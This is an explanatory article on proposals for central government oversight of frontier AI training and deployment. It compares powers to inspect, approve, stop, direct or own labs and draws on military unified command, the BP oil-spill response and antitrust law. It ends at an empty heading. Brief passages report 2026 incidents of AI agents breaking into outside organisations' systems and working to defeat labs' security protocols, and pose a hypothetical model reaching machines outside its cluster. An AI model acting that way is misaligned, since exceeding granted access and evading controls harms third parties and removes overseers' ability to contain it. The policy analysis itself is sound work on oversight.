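# Central operational oversight of frontier AI training and deployment

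## What would it mean to oversee frontier AI centrally?

Proposals for central operational oversight of frontier AI would have one authority, or a small set of them, watch, approve, stop or direct the training and use of the most capable AI systems at every company that builds them. At present those companies mostly make these decisions themselves, within the laws of the places where they work. The proposals range from placing an outside examiner in each company to a state project that takes the companies over, so someone can support one version and strongly oppose another.

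Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge", so a frontier model of two years ago may be an ordinary one now. Only a few companies (labs, for short) train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such labs in the United States and puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

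### From training run to release

A model begins with a training run, a computation lasting days to months that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across nearly the whole internet. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the older view was that pretraining took about 99 percent of the computation. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow.

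The change affects how much a central office would have to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for a domestic regulator partly because frontier runs are rare, since only a few companies can do them, and only once or twice a year. A small office could follow a handful of giant runs, but it would find it harder to follow a steady stream of shorter post-training runs, any of which might add a worrying capability.

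Once a training run ends, the lab can deploy the model, which means putting it to use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Release means giving it to customers or the public. Internal use generally comes first, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that this will hold for the most advanced future systems. Staff also tend to get a less restricted model than customers do. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that can write to experimental code or launch training runs themselves. Nobody outside the lab sees this internal use, which produces none of the user complaints, press stories and independent tests that a released product does. By the time a model is released,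 it may already have helped to build its successor.

After releasing a model, a lab usually still runs it on computers the lab controls or rents, so the lab can monitor, change or withdraw it. If the lab publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the lab can't shut those copies down.

A lab can hold back training, internal use and release separately, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research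 on future ones, and is pausing the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic imposed these limits on itself and could lift them without anyone else's approval.

Whether that is good enough became a pressing question in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) got into outside organisations' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed break-ins by their own models, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* shows. Because these incidents happened on other people's computers, one could no longer treat a lab's decision to start or halt something as the lab's own business. The US federal government gave labs orders, including an export directive in June. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order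 N-9-26* (2026) cited agents working to defeat the labs' security protocols.

### A rule and a switch

"Oversight" can mean writing rules for labs or intervening in their work as it happens. California proposed both in November 2026. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state safety standards, with independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. They also include authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

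Operational oversight means authority over particular training runs and deployments as they happen. Suppose that six weeks into a run, engineers find that the half-trained model has been reaching machines outside its own cluster. A law that requires safety tests can do little at that point, though it might support a penalty the next year. An official with authority over the run can end it within the hour.

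California officials could use the proposed power only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Their order would take effect immediately, though the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backstop for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. The plan, popularly called a "kill switch", would cover training as well as finished products, since labs would have to prepare containment procedures that include stopping training, according to the Emirati newspaper Al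 Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

None of this is law, and California has no such power today. Its frontier AI statute, SB 53, took effect in 2026 and relies almost entirely on rules. The bill provides for assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and a civil penalty that the Attorney General enforces, according to the California Legislature's summary. A developer has 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A lab could meet all these duties while a dangerous run continued.

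Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, explain the gap by separating the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Labs build the systems and also make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine them and warn of problems. As of October 2026, they had found no lab that described anyone outside the company with the authority to stop anything. Even within Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

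A switch is harder for a government to use than a rule. The official needs current information, the technical judgement to interpret it, and the nerve to impose a very large cost on a company based on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest of those powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

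### Five powers

Proposals call the overseeing body by names such as agency, commission, department or institute, but the name is a poor guide to how much authority the body would gain. It is more useful to ask which of five powers it would have: to inspect, approve, stop, direct or own. This scale, devised for this reference, runs roughly from the weakest power to the strongest.

Inspection is the power to see what a lab is doing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, lists requests for information, site investigations and mandatory audits as the usual means. It also points out that all enforcement depends on adequate information. An embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with continuing access inside a lab, can inspect but may have no other power.

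An authority with the power to approve can withhold permission until a lab has satisfied it. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes this process in stages. The lab prepares a plan for safe and secure training, and can begin the run only once the regulator approves the plan. During the run, the regulator writes the requirements for deployment and the lab plans experiments to show that it meets them. The regulator decides on certification after training, and the model is monitored for incidents after deployment.

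A stop order is a binding instruction to halt a training run or withdraw a model. If an official with the power to issue one does nothing, the run continues, whereas a run that needs approval can't start until the official acts. Requiring approval therefore delays every run it covers, including the harmless ones. A stop power places little burden on a well-behaved lab, but it fails if nobody notices the problem in time.

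An authority that directs a lab tells it what to do, in addition to approving or refusing its plans. It might require the lab to spend computing capacity on safety work, or to keep a certain model out of AI research. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, is close to both stopping and directing. The cap would not have to end any particular run, but the state would help decide how a lab uses its own models. Amodei has asked for a similar federal law that would make labs wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next generation, and would let an agency extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

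Under ownership, the authority holds the models and computers and employs the staff, so there is no separate lab to instruct. Part-ownership is also possible. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes both a domestic regulator and a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies.

Each power means something different at each stage of a model's life. The table gives one example for every combination.

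| Power | Training | Internal deployment | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Examine the plan, logs and computers | See who and what uses the model, with which permissions | Check or repeat the safety tests | Receive incident reports, audit use |
| Approve | License a run before it starts | Clear a finished model for work inside the lab | Certify a model for customers | Clear major updates |
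| Stop | Halt a run in progress | Shut off a model or its agents | Block a launch | Withdraw a model from customers |
| Direct | Set the size or purpose of runs | Assign models to safety work | Choose who gets access first | Order a fix or tighter limits |
| Own | Carry out the run | Employ the people who use the model | Decide on release as its maker | Operate the service |

In early 2026, existing law fell mostly in the top row of the table, and even there its coverage of the left column was weak. Kwon and Casper compared 2025 legislation and found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use through quarterly summaries but provide no independent way to verify them. A proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and weights, but it could be enforced only after a lab released a system externally.

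Newer proposals would give authorities more power over AI labs, including before a model is released. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's principles include giving authorities the power to block training and internal use as well as general release. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats, would combine permits for advanced AI work with complete access to a lab's digital and physical infrastructure. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* summarises a proposed California ballot measure that would create a commission to audit labs, certify them annually and issue emergency orders. The commission could also delay an expansion of capabilities in limited circumstances.

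The powers can be granted in any order. An emergency official could have the power to stop work without any say over which training runs begin. Some combinations make little sense, though. The worst is probably the power to stop without the power to inspect, because the official would learn of a problem only if the lab chose to report it.

### Two meanings of "central"

People use "central" in two senses. An authority can be central over labs, meaning that one body oversees OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest instead of each lab policing itself or answering to its own examiner. An authority can also be central over governments, meaning that one body acts where each state or country would otherwise have its own authority.

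The argument for central authority over AI labs is based on competition. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only its own work, so a lab that pauses alone may lose its position without making the world safer. An authority with power over all the labs could slow them all at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues, however, favour a polycentric arrangement and do not conclude that a single centre is needed. In their arrangement, several partly independent bodies each hold some leverage and watch one another.

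Centralising oversight across governments responds to the complaint that their rules are inconsistent. Many rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could count that computation differently. A model might then be covered in one state but not another, even if the two statutes look alike. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the US government's stated goal as a federal framework that can override (pre-empt) differing state laws and reduce the burden on companies.

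Central oversight and a single national policy can exist without each other. A Californian commission would oversee a large part of the industry, since by the state's own count 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, but California would still be one government among many. Amodei wants federal powers over the frontier labs but would let states set stricter rules than federal law in many areas. Congress could also override the state laws without creating a body to oversee the labs, which would leave the United States with a single national policy on frontier AI but no official able to halt a training run.

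## How does a unified command work, and has one ever included private companies?

The term "unified command" has two established meanings in the United States. In the armed forces, it means that one officer commands units from several services. In emergency response, it means that officials from several agencies manage an incident jointly, without any of them commanding the others. Someone who wants a unified command for AI labs could mean either. A lab would take orders under the military version but might help give them under the emergency version. The emergency version has included a private company. In 2010, BP was part of the unified command that responded to its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

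No published proposal appears to apply the military doctrine of unified command by name to the AI labs, though some people make the comparison implicitly by calling for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The US military is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to lead its own use of drones, robots and AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, and it is due to become a full command by October 2027. Its commander will direct military units, not the companies that train the models.

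### One commander over several services

Unity of command is the military principle that all forces with one purpose answer to a single commander, who has the authority to direct them all. The US military counts it among its twelve principles of joint operations, meaning operations by more than one service. Without it, two commanders directing forces in the same area can each give a sensible order that ruins the other's plan, and neither has the authority to resolve the conflict.

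Often nobody can have that authority, because allied governments keep control of their own troops and a general can't give orders to diplomats or aid agencies. US doctrine then relies instead on unity of effort, which is coordination toward a shared aim among organisations that have no common commander. These organisations usually work through shared plans and coordinating committees. Cooperation is voluntary, so an organisation that dislikes the plan can stop taking part.

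The US military applies unity of command through its combatant commands, of which there are currently 11. In each, one officer directs units from two or more services. Seven cover regions, such as Europe or Africa, and four cover functions, such as transport or cyber operations. The secretary of defense recommends a four-star general or admiral to lead each command, the president nominates that officer, and the Senate confirms the appointment. Orders run from the president through the secretary to the commander.

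A commander can't delegate combatant command authority, the broadest form of authority, but can delegate the part of it called operational control. An officer with operational control can organise the assigned units, give them tasks, set their objectives and issue the orders needed for the mission. Operational control doesn't normally include discipline, internal administration or the training of individual units, which fall under administrative control. The departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force keep that control. By law, they "organize, train and equip" forces and then assign them to the combatant commands.

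The people who train a ship's crew don't direct it in battle, even though they presumably know it best, because a single operation may need ships, aircraft and ground troops at once. If each service directed its own part, nobody below the secretary of defense could decide whose needs came first. The split also lets the services plan years ahead, recruiting people and buying equipment, while the commander runs the current operation. The same split in AI would leave labs to hire researchers and build data centres, while an outside official decided which training runs and deployments went ahead. That official would have the power to direct labs, which is well beyond what most regulators have.

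### How the services lost control of operations

The US military services resisted unified command for decades. In Europe during the Second World War, Allied forces fought under a single supreme commander, General Dwight Eisenhower. In the Pacific, the United States had two commands, partly because its bases were far apart and partly because of Army-Navy rivalry and General Douglas MacArthur's ego. President Harry Truman approved the first plan for permanent unified commands in December 1946. Even then, each command worked with the head of one service, who acted as agent for all the service chiefs. A 1958 reorganisation gave the commands a more direct line to civilian leaders, but the services kept considerable influence over how their own units fought.

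Two operations in the 1980s persuaded Congress to go further. In April 1980, US forces tried to rescue American hostages in Tehran, using Army commandos, Air Force transport planes and Navy helicopters with mostly Marine pilots. At a desert staging site, too few helicopters were still working, so the commanders called off the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter struck a transport plane, killing eight servicemen. The units had largely trained separately, and it was unclear who was in charge at the site. In October 1983, the United States invaded Grenada and won within days, but Army troops had trouble reaching Navy ships by radio, and no single officer commanded both the soldiers and the Marines on the ground.

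Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Under the act, combatant commanders report to the secretary of defense, who reports to the president. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and the secretary and may pass on their orders, but doesn't command any combat forces. The service chiefs prepare forces for the combatant commanders to use. Congress also wanted future generals and admirals to have joint education so that they would understand the other services. This change took hold more slowly, and the Navy in particular has often obtained waivers for its senior admirals.

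A unified command can also be divided again. In 2006, the American-led headquarters in Afghanistan passed control of the ground fight to the International Security Assistance Force, a coalition under NATO. After that, US Central Command, NATO and US Special Operations Command each directed part of the war, which caused serious operational problems, though a single commander might not have won the war either. Even close allies fighting the same enemy in the same country couldn't keep their forces under one officer.

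### Several commanders with one plan

Emergency services often face this problem, because a fire or flood can cross a county line. They use the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising a response, which California's fire agencies developed in the 1970s. Usually, one incident commander runs the response. When several agencies or jurisdictions share responsibility, they can form a unified command instead.

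Suppose a train carrying chlorine derails on the border between two counties. Both counties' fire departments and the state's environmental agency have a duty to respond. Each agency picks an incident commander who already holds authority within it. The three commanders share a command post, where they see the same information, and agree on what to do first, such as evacuating a nearby town. They then approve one incident action plan, which typically covers the next 12 or 24 hours. A single staff carries it out, so one operations chief can send crews from either county to the same street without waiting for two sets of instructions. The commanders also give the public one account of what is happening. When the period ends, they review the results and approve the next plan.

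Each agency keeps its own legal authority. Neither fire chief can order the other county to pay for the evacuation or tell the state agency to waive a pollution rule. This makes the arrangement much easier to accept than a merger, since an agency gives up no authority by joining. The weakness is that the commanders have to agree. If they can't, nobody in the command post has the authority to break the tie, and the dispute has to go to someone outside it.

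### BP's seat in the command

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it for BP. The blast killed 11 workers, and the rig sank two days later. The top of the well was 5,000 feet under water, where only remotely operated vehicles could reach it. Oil flowed for 87 days. The government estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, which BP considered much too high.

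The law already gave BP a part in the response. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Together with the Clean Water Act, it empowers the president to direct federal, state and private efforts to remove oil, and makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up. The National Contingency Plan, a set of federal regulations, also brings that company, the "responsible party", into the command itself. *Unified Command*, from the drilling contractors' trade association IADC, describes a structure that joined BP with federal and state officials.

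*Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff draft for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential inquiry into the spill, gives two practical reasons for including the polluter. The company knows its own equipment, and since it must pay in the end, it is simpler to have it pay from the start than to sue it later. By 19 September 2010, BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the response.

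A Coast Guard officer, the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, had the final say if members of this command disagreed, whereas the three commanders at the train crash were equals. In a spill that seriously threatened public health or welfare, the coordinator had to direct the whole response. The coordinator could therefore approve, stop and direct BP's work, though BP and its contractors owned most of the equipment.

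BP's plans for the well went through several rounds of approval. BP engineers in Houston drafted a procedure, and officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, which then regulated offshore drilling, helped them identify hazards. Those officials approved the procedure and sent it to the regional headquarters in Louisiana, where a senior Minerals Management Service official reviewed it again. The coordinator then gave final approval.

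About ten days after the explosion, Admiral Thad Allen, then head of the Coast Guard, became the first National Incident Commander. Despite the title, the regulations mostly gave him the job of coordinating resources nationally and speaking to the public. Allen saw his job as taking political pressure off the officers nearer the oil so they could get on with the response.

His legal authority was also less secure than it looked. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), Allen explains that he lost the powers of his old job when he stepped down as head of the service on 25 May. He could still give BP binding directions only because the secretary of homeland security, Janet Napolitano, had delegated that power to him. She had not delegated the separate power to issue administrative orders, so he would have needed the coordinator to issue them. Allen sent 17 directives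 to BP on stopping the flow from the well. He later recommended that future commanders receive both powers automatically.

The formal chain and the real one soon diverged:

| Participant | Formal position | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BP | Had to respond and pay, under federal direction | Ran the work at the well and proposed most of the methods |
| Federal On-Scene Coordinator | Could overrule BP and the states | Approved BP's plans, but lost control of decisions on chemical dispersants to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency |
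| National Incident Commander | Coordinated nationally and directed BP through delegated power | Gave BP 17 directives and handled politicians and the press |
| Governors | Had a state representative in the command | All five on the Gulf took over that role themselves at some point |
| Energy secretary and his scientists | Had no role in the plan | Gained a veto over BP's work on the well |

Gulf governors were used to hurricanes, where states lead the response with federal support. In an oil spill, the federal government leads and states support it. Advisers to Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, reportedly spent days working out which system applied. Jindal then made himself the state's representative, which slowed decisions because they all had to go through his office.

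BP also weakened the command by paying governments outside it. On 5 May, it gave $25 million each to Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida, and it later gave smaller sums directly to Louisiana parishes. Some of these governments bought boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, which left less for the command to send where it was most useful. Allen believed some local efforts were ineffective and might do lasting ecological harm.

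A central authority can move resources quickly, but pressure from above also meant that in this case it sometimes moved them for the sake of appearances. At the end of May, President Barack Obama promised to triple federal personnel and resources. Coast Guard officers thought they were already using everything they had, but they increased the numbers and filed regular reports titled "Status on Tripling". Allen's staff felt they had to buy every oil-skimming vessel they could find, even though responders on the coast said they had enough.

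### Authority without expertise

The government's biggest difficulty was that it needed BP. One command post was in BP's Houston headquarters, and BP employees held positions throughout the organisation. National Commission staff found that in some parts of it, a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. BP also controlled the underwater vehicles and all access to the wellhead, so government scientists who wanted pictures or samples had to go through the company.

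The drilling regulator had at most four or five people in Houston. One worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend, according to *Stopping the Spill*, another staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. The regulator's people checked whether BP's plans were safe and legal, but not whether they would work. When senior officials asked two of them what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

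An official who took over a frontier lab might well give the same answer. The lab's engineers know how they trained the model, where it is running and which changes are likely to break it, and few people in government have comparable experience. BP could at least get help from rivals. ConocoPhillips, Exxon and Shell sent people, as did the world's four specialist well-control companies, and the government eventually consulted outside industry experts too.

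The approval process worked badly while officials lacked their own expertise. In early May, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak to collect the oil. It had told Interior Department leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High", though a BP executive, Doug Suttles, later said the company's engineers had put it at 50 percent at best. Other experts told the inquiry that people in the industry widely expected gas and seawater to form an icy slush and clog the dome, and it did. Federal officials had approved the operation without seriously examining BP's forecast or its plan for the slush.

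They also had a poor idea of how much oil was escaping. An early BP estimate of 1,000 barrels a day stood until 28 April, when government scientists raised it to 5,000. The government now puts the flow in early May at roughly 60,000. BP had a reason to keep control of the measurements, because its civil penalty depended on the number of barrels. According to the staff papers, the government shouldn't have left the estimate to a company with that financial interest, though the papers don't accuse BP of falsifying it.

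The error mattered in late May, when BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down. On the first day, a BP engineer told a senior official that the method wouldn't work if more than 13,000 barrels a day were flowing. The official replied that the government was about to estimate the flow at no less than 12,000 to 25,000. BP went ahead with the coordinator's approval, and all three attempts failed.

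That night, BP engineers met, sometimes behind closed doors, to work out why. Lars Herbst of the drilling regulator and Admiral Kevin Cook, Allen's representative in Houston, walked into one of the meetings and said they had a right to be there. The BP staff were surprised, since government officials apparently hadn't insisted on attending before. National Commission staff call this a turning point. For more than five weeks, the government had had the legal power to direct BP but had not made full use of its power to inspect what BP was doing.

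Oversight became much closer afterwards. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had assembled a team of scientists in mid-May, but they first had to learn the basics of deepwater drilling. Engineers from the government's national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters while the drilling regulator's staff worked on the third, and one member of that staff who spent more than two months there never dealt with the engineers. By mid-June, the scientists had a formal process to demand information and action from BP. The company began to seek their approval before sending its plans to Allen. On 15 July, BP closed the valves on a new cap and the oil stopped.

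Closer oversight may also have had drawbacks. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog about the industry, claims that Chu halted the top kill over the objections of BP engineers, and that continuing would probably have ended the spill 48 days sooner. Its best evidence is that the well held when BP sealed it in July, so fears of a damaged well had been exaggerated. But members of Chu's team and BP executives both told the inquiry that they had agreed to stop. Several government scientists also came to believe that the mud had failed because the oil was flowing too fast, which would have defeated the top kill even in a sound well. The inquiry's account is more convincing because both sides support it.

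In the two staff papers, which were preliminary and didn't represent the commissioners' views, the staff found that the command took shape too slowly, partly because responders expected BP to bring the well under control. Cabinet officials then bypassed the committees that were supposed to advise the command, which left responders unsure who could decide what. The staff also found that BP built new equipment very quickly and that the government learned to supervise the work effectively. They concluded that a company in BP's position probably has to play a large part, because the industry knows things the government doesn't. They suggested that officials watch most closely where the company's interests differ from the public's, as they did over the flow rate. They left open whether BP's leading role had made the response worse.

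Allen defended the system he had helped to run. He blamed many of its troubles on what he called its "political and social nullification", meaning that the public and many officials never accepted the role the law gave to BP. But on 27 September 2010, he told the commission that an independent third party should oversee future clean-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil spill response chief calls for third party to manage future disasters* (2010). In one version of the idea, an outsider would have approved spending on the company's behalf through a blind trust, so that nobody could suspect the company of cutting corners to protect its shareholders. Allen dropped the proposal in his own report four days later, writing that people had confused their distrust of BP with a flaw in the law and that the existing rules should stay.

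## How does governing private labs in many countries differ from commanding forces?

BP dealt with one national government, at one well, under the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress had passed two decades earlier. A frontier lab may train a model in one American state, run it on rented computers in several countries and sell it in dozens, while its rivals do much the same. No government has authority over all of that, and no comparable law settles whose orders take precedence. Anyone proposing a commander for AI has to explain how much of military command would carry over to private companies. Some of it would, partly because soldiers follow orders less reliably than outsiders assume.

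### The duty to obey

A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence, and can't resign in the middle of an operation. A company must follow the law, including any order that a law allows an official to give, but it can refuse anything else officials ask of it, and its engineers can quit.

In 1952, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president's command of the armed forces didn't extend to private factories at home. Steelworkers had been about to strike during the Korean War, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The steel companies sued, and less than two months after the order, the Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. It found that Congress hadn't authorised the seizure either.

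An authority over AI labs would therefore need a legislature to grant its powers in advance. Congress hasn't done this for frontier AI. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), federal policy still relies on an accord that President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed in September. The accord consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits. Because it is voluntary, a company that broke its promise would not be disobeying an order.

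Military obedience has limits too. Under the US doctrine of mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves the methods to subordinates, who can see things the commander can't. A regulator would be doing something similar if it set a lab a safety goal and let the lab's engineers work out how to meet it.

In a coalition, officers also answer to their own governments. In June 1999, Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, ahead of NATO. The alliance's supreme commander, the American General Wesley Clark, ordered the British general on the ground, Michael Jackson, to block the runway. Jackson refused, and the British government backed him. In Afghanistan, many governments set limits, known as caveats, on where and how their troops could fight. A central office over labs in several countries would be much more like these coalitions than like a US combatant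 command, because each government could stop its own companies from following the office's orders.

### Private property and the courts

The state owns the ships and weapons its officers command, but a lab owns its model weights and often rents its computers from a cloud company. An official who wants to halt a training run might therefore have to give orders to two firms.

But a government can direct equipment it doesn't own. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, US airlines agree by contract to provide aircraft to the military in an emergency, and in return they can bid for government business in peacetime. In August 2021, the Pentagon called up 18 aircraft from six airlines to carry people who had fled Afghanistan. Military planners chose the missions, while the airlines flew and maintained their own planes. A government could offer labs a similar bargain, in which a lab that wants public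 contracts agrees beforehand to accept certain orders. This would avoid Truman's problem because the company would have consented, but it wouldn't bind a lab that didn't want the contracts.

Companies can also challenge an order in court. A soldier who thinks an order is unlawful can refuse it and defend the refusal at a court martial, but can't get a judge to suspend an offensive during the case. Judicial review protects a lab from an official who has misread the evidence or is punishing the company for political reasons, but it takes time. The delay matters less if the order takes effect before the hearing, as under California's proposed shutdown power, because an official can still stop a dangerous run immediately. If a court has to approve the order first, the run may finish before the hearing.

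### Rivals who know more than the overseer

The Army and the Navy compete for money and prestige, but both gain when their side wins. A lab, by contrast, gains when its rival has to stop, because the halt gives it time to catch up or pull ahead. Each lab therefore has a reason to describe its competitor's model as the dangerous one, and a halted lab has a reason to suspect favouritism. An authority could avoid this by stopping every lab at once, but it would then have to justify halting companies that had done nothing wrong.

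Governments also have mixed aims. The Associated Press notes that Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine for the stock market. An American official with the power to stop a training run would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against a fairly certain loss to the U.S. economy and perhaps an advantage to China. Generals face hard trade-offs too, but they don't usually have to weigh a military victory against its effect on the stock market.

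The two also differ in expertise. A general has normally spent decades in the force he or she commands, while an official overseeing a lab would often come from outside the industry and depend on the lab's engineers, as the Coast Guard depended on BP's. The UK has done a good deal to close this gap through its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, which has its own technical staff and tests frontier models. AISI may know enough to give labs sensible orders, but it has no authority to do so and relies on voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that a lab doesn't have to give AISI a model before release, disclose an incident or act when AISI's safety assessment differs from the lab's.

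The comparison with BP may overstate how well the labs understand their own systems. BP's engineers knew how a well worked, even if they misjudged this one. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why the models behave as they do. If so, the lab's own staff are partly guessing, and an outside official is less far behind them than it seems. This weakens the argument that only the company is competent to decide.

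### Leaving a country, or never arriving

Unlike a military division, a private lab that dislikes its orders can move at least part of its work to another country. It can register a company abroad and copy a model's weights there fairly easily. Data centres, power supplies and research staff are much harder to relocate, and US controls on the export of advanced chips limit where a lab could rebuild. A lab's threat to do its next training run elsewhere is therefore more believable than a threat to move the whole company.

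A lab can stay out of a country more easily than it can leave one. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that labs delayed or withheld 7 percent of their US-released models in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK has no frontier AI statute, so its 7 percent must have other causes, perhaps privacy rules or ordinary commercial choices. The extra four points in the EU are a better guide to how its heavier rules might affect releases, though they could also have other causes.

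UK copyright law shows how a country can lose all control over AI training. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in the autumn that copyright already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but probably not a prosecution. Either way, a developer can avoid the problem by training in another country. The picture agency Getty Images dropped the training claim from its lawsuit against the British company Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Developers could avoid a British power to stop training runs in the same way.

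### Why the labs can't simply agree among themselves

The Army and the Navy can agree on a plan without a special law, but antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) restricts agreements between competing companies. Unity of effort, the military's usual substitute when no single commander can be in charge, is therefore legally risky for labs.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes ways labs might want to work together. They could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses to each other, share safety methods or pool computing power for safety work. They could also agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. Felstead identifies four antitrust concerns with such arrangements: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

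Sharing a method for detecting deception in a model is probably fairly safe under competition law. A joint pause is much harder to defend, because to a competition lawyer it looks a lot like a cartel. If three labs agree that none of them will train a larger model until all three have passed a set of tests, their customers have to wait for a better product, and the labs can keep charging for the old ones without fear that a rival will undercut them with something new.

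A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust law. In the 1970s, an American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that defence, because a group of competitors can't decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. A court might be more lenient toward a short pause with a clear technical purpose, but a lab that relied on this would be risking the company.

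Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter labs from working together, even if they would win it. In 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on when competitors could work together, and Anthropic asked the same year for guidance on safety work in particular. The labs have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a voluntary scheme for exchanging information, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works.

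A central authority would remove much of this difficulty, because a lab that obeys a stop order hasn't agreed on anything with its rivals, even if they all receive the same order at the same time. Governments can also legally protect an agreement without commanding anyone. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies that join a plan sponsored and supervised by the US government gain a defence against antitrust claims. The federal emergency agency FEMA used this provision in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. Felstead would like Congress to consider protections modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

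A handful of dominant labs with an antitrust exemption might agree on limits that newcomers can't meet. An American exemption also wouldn't bind the European Commission or any other competition authority, so labs that sell worldwide would need several exemptions before they could all pause with confidence.

### Perrow's dilemma

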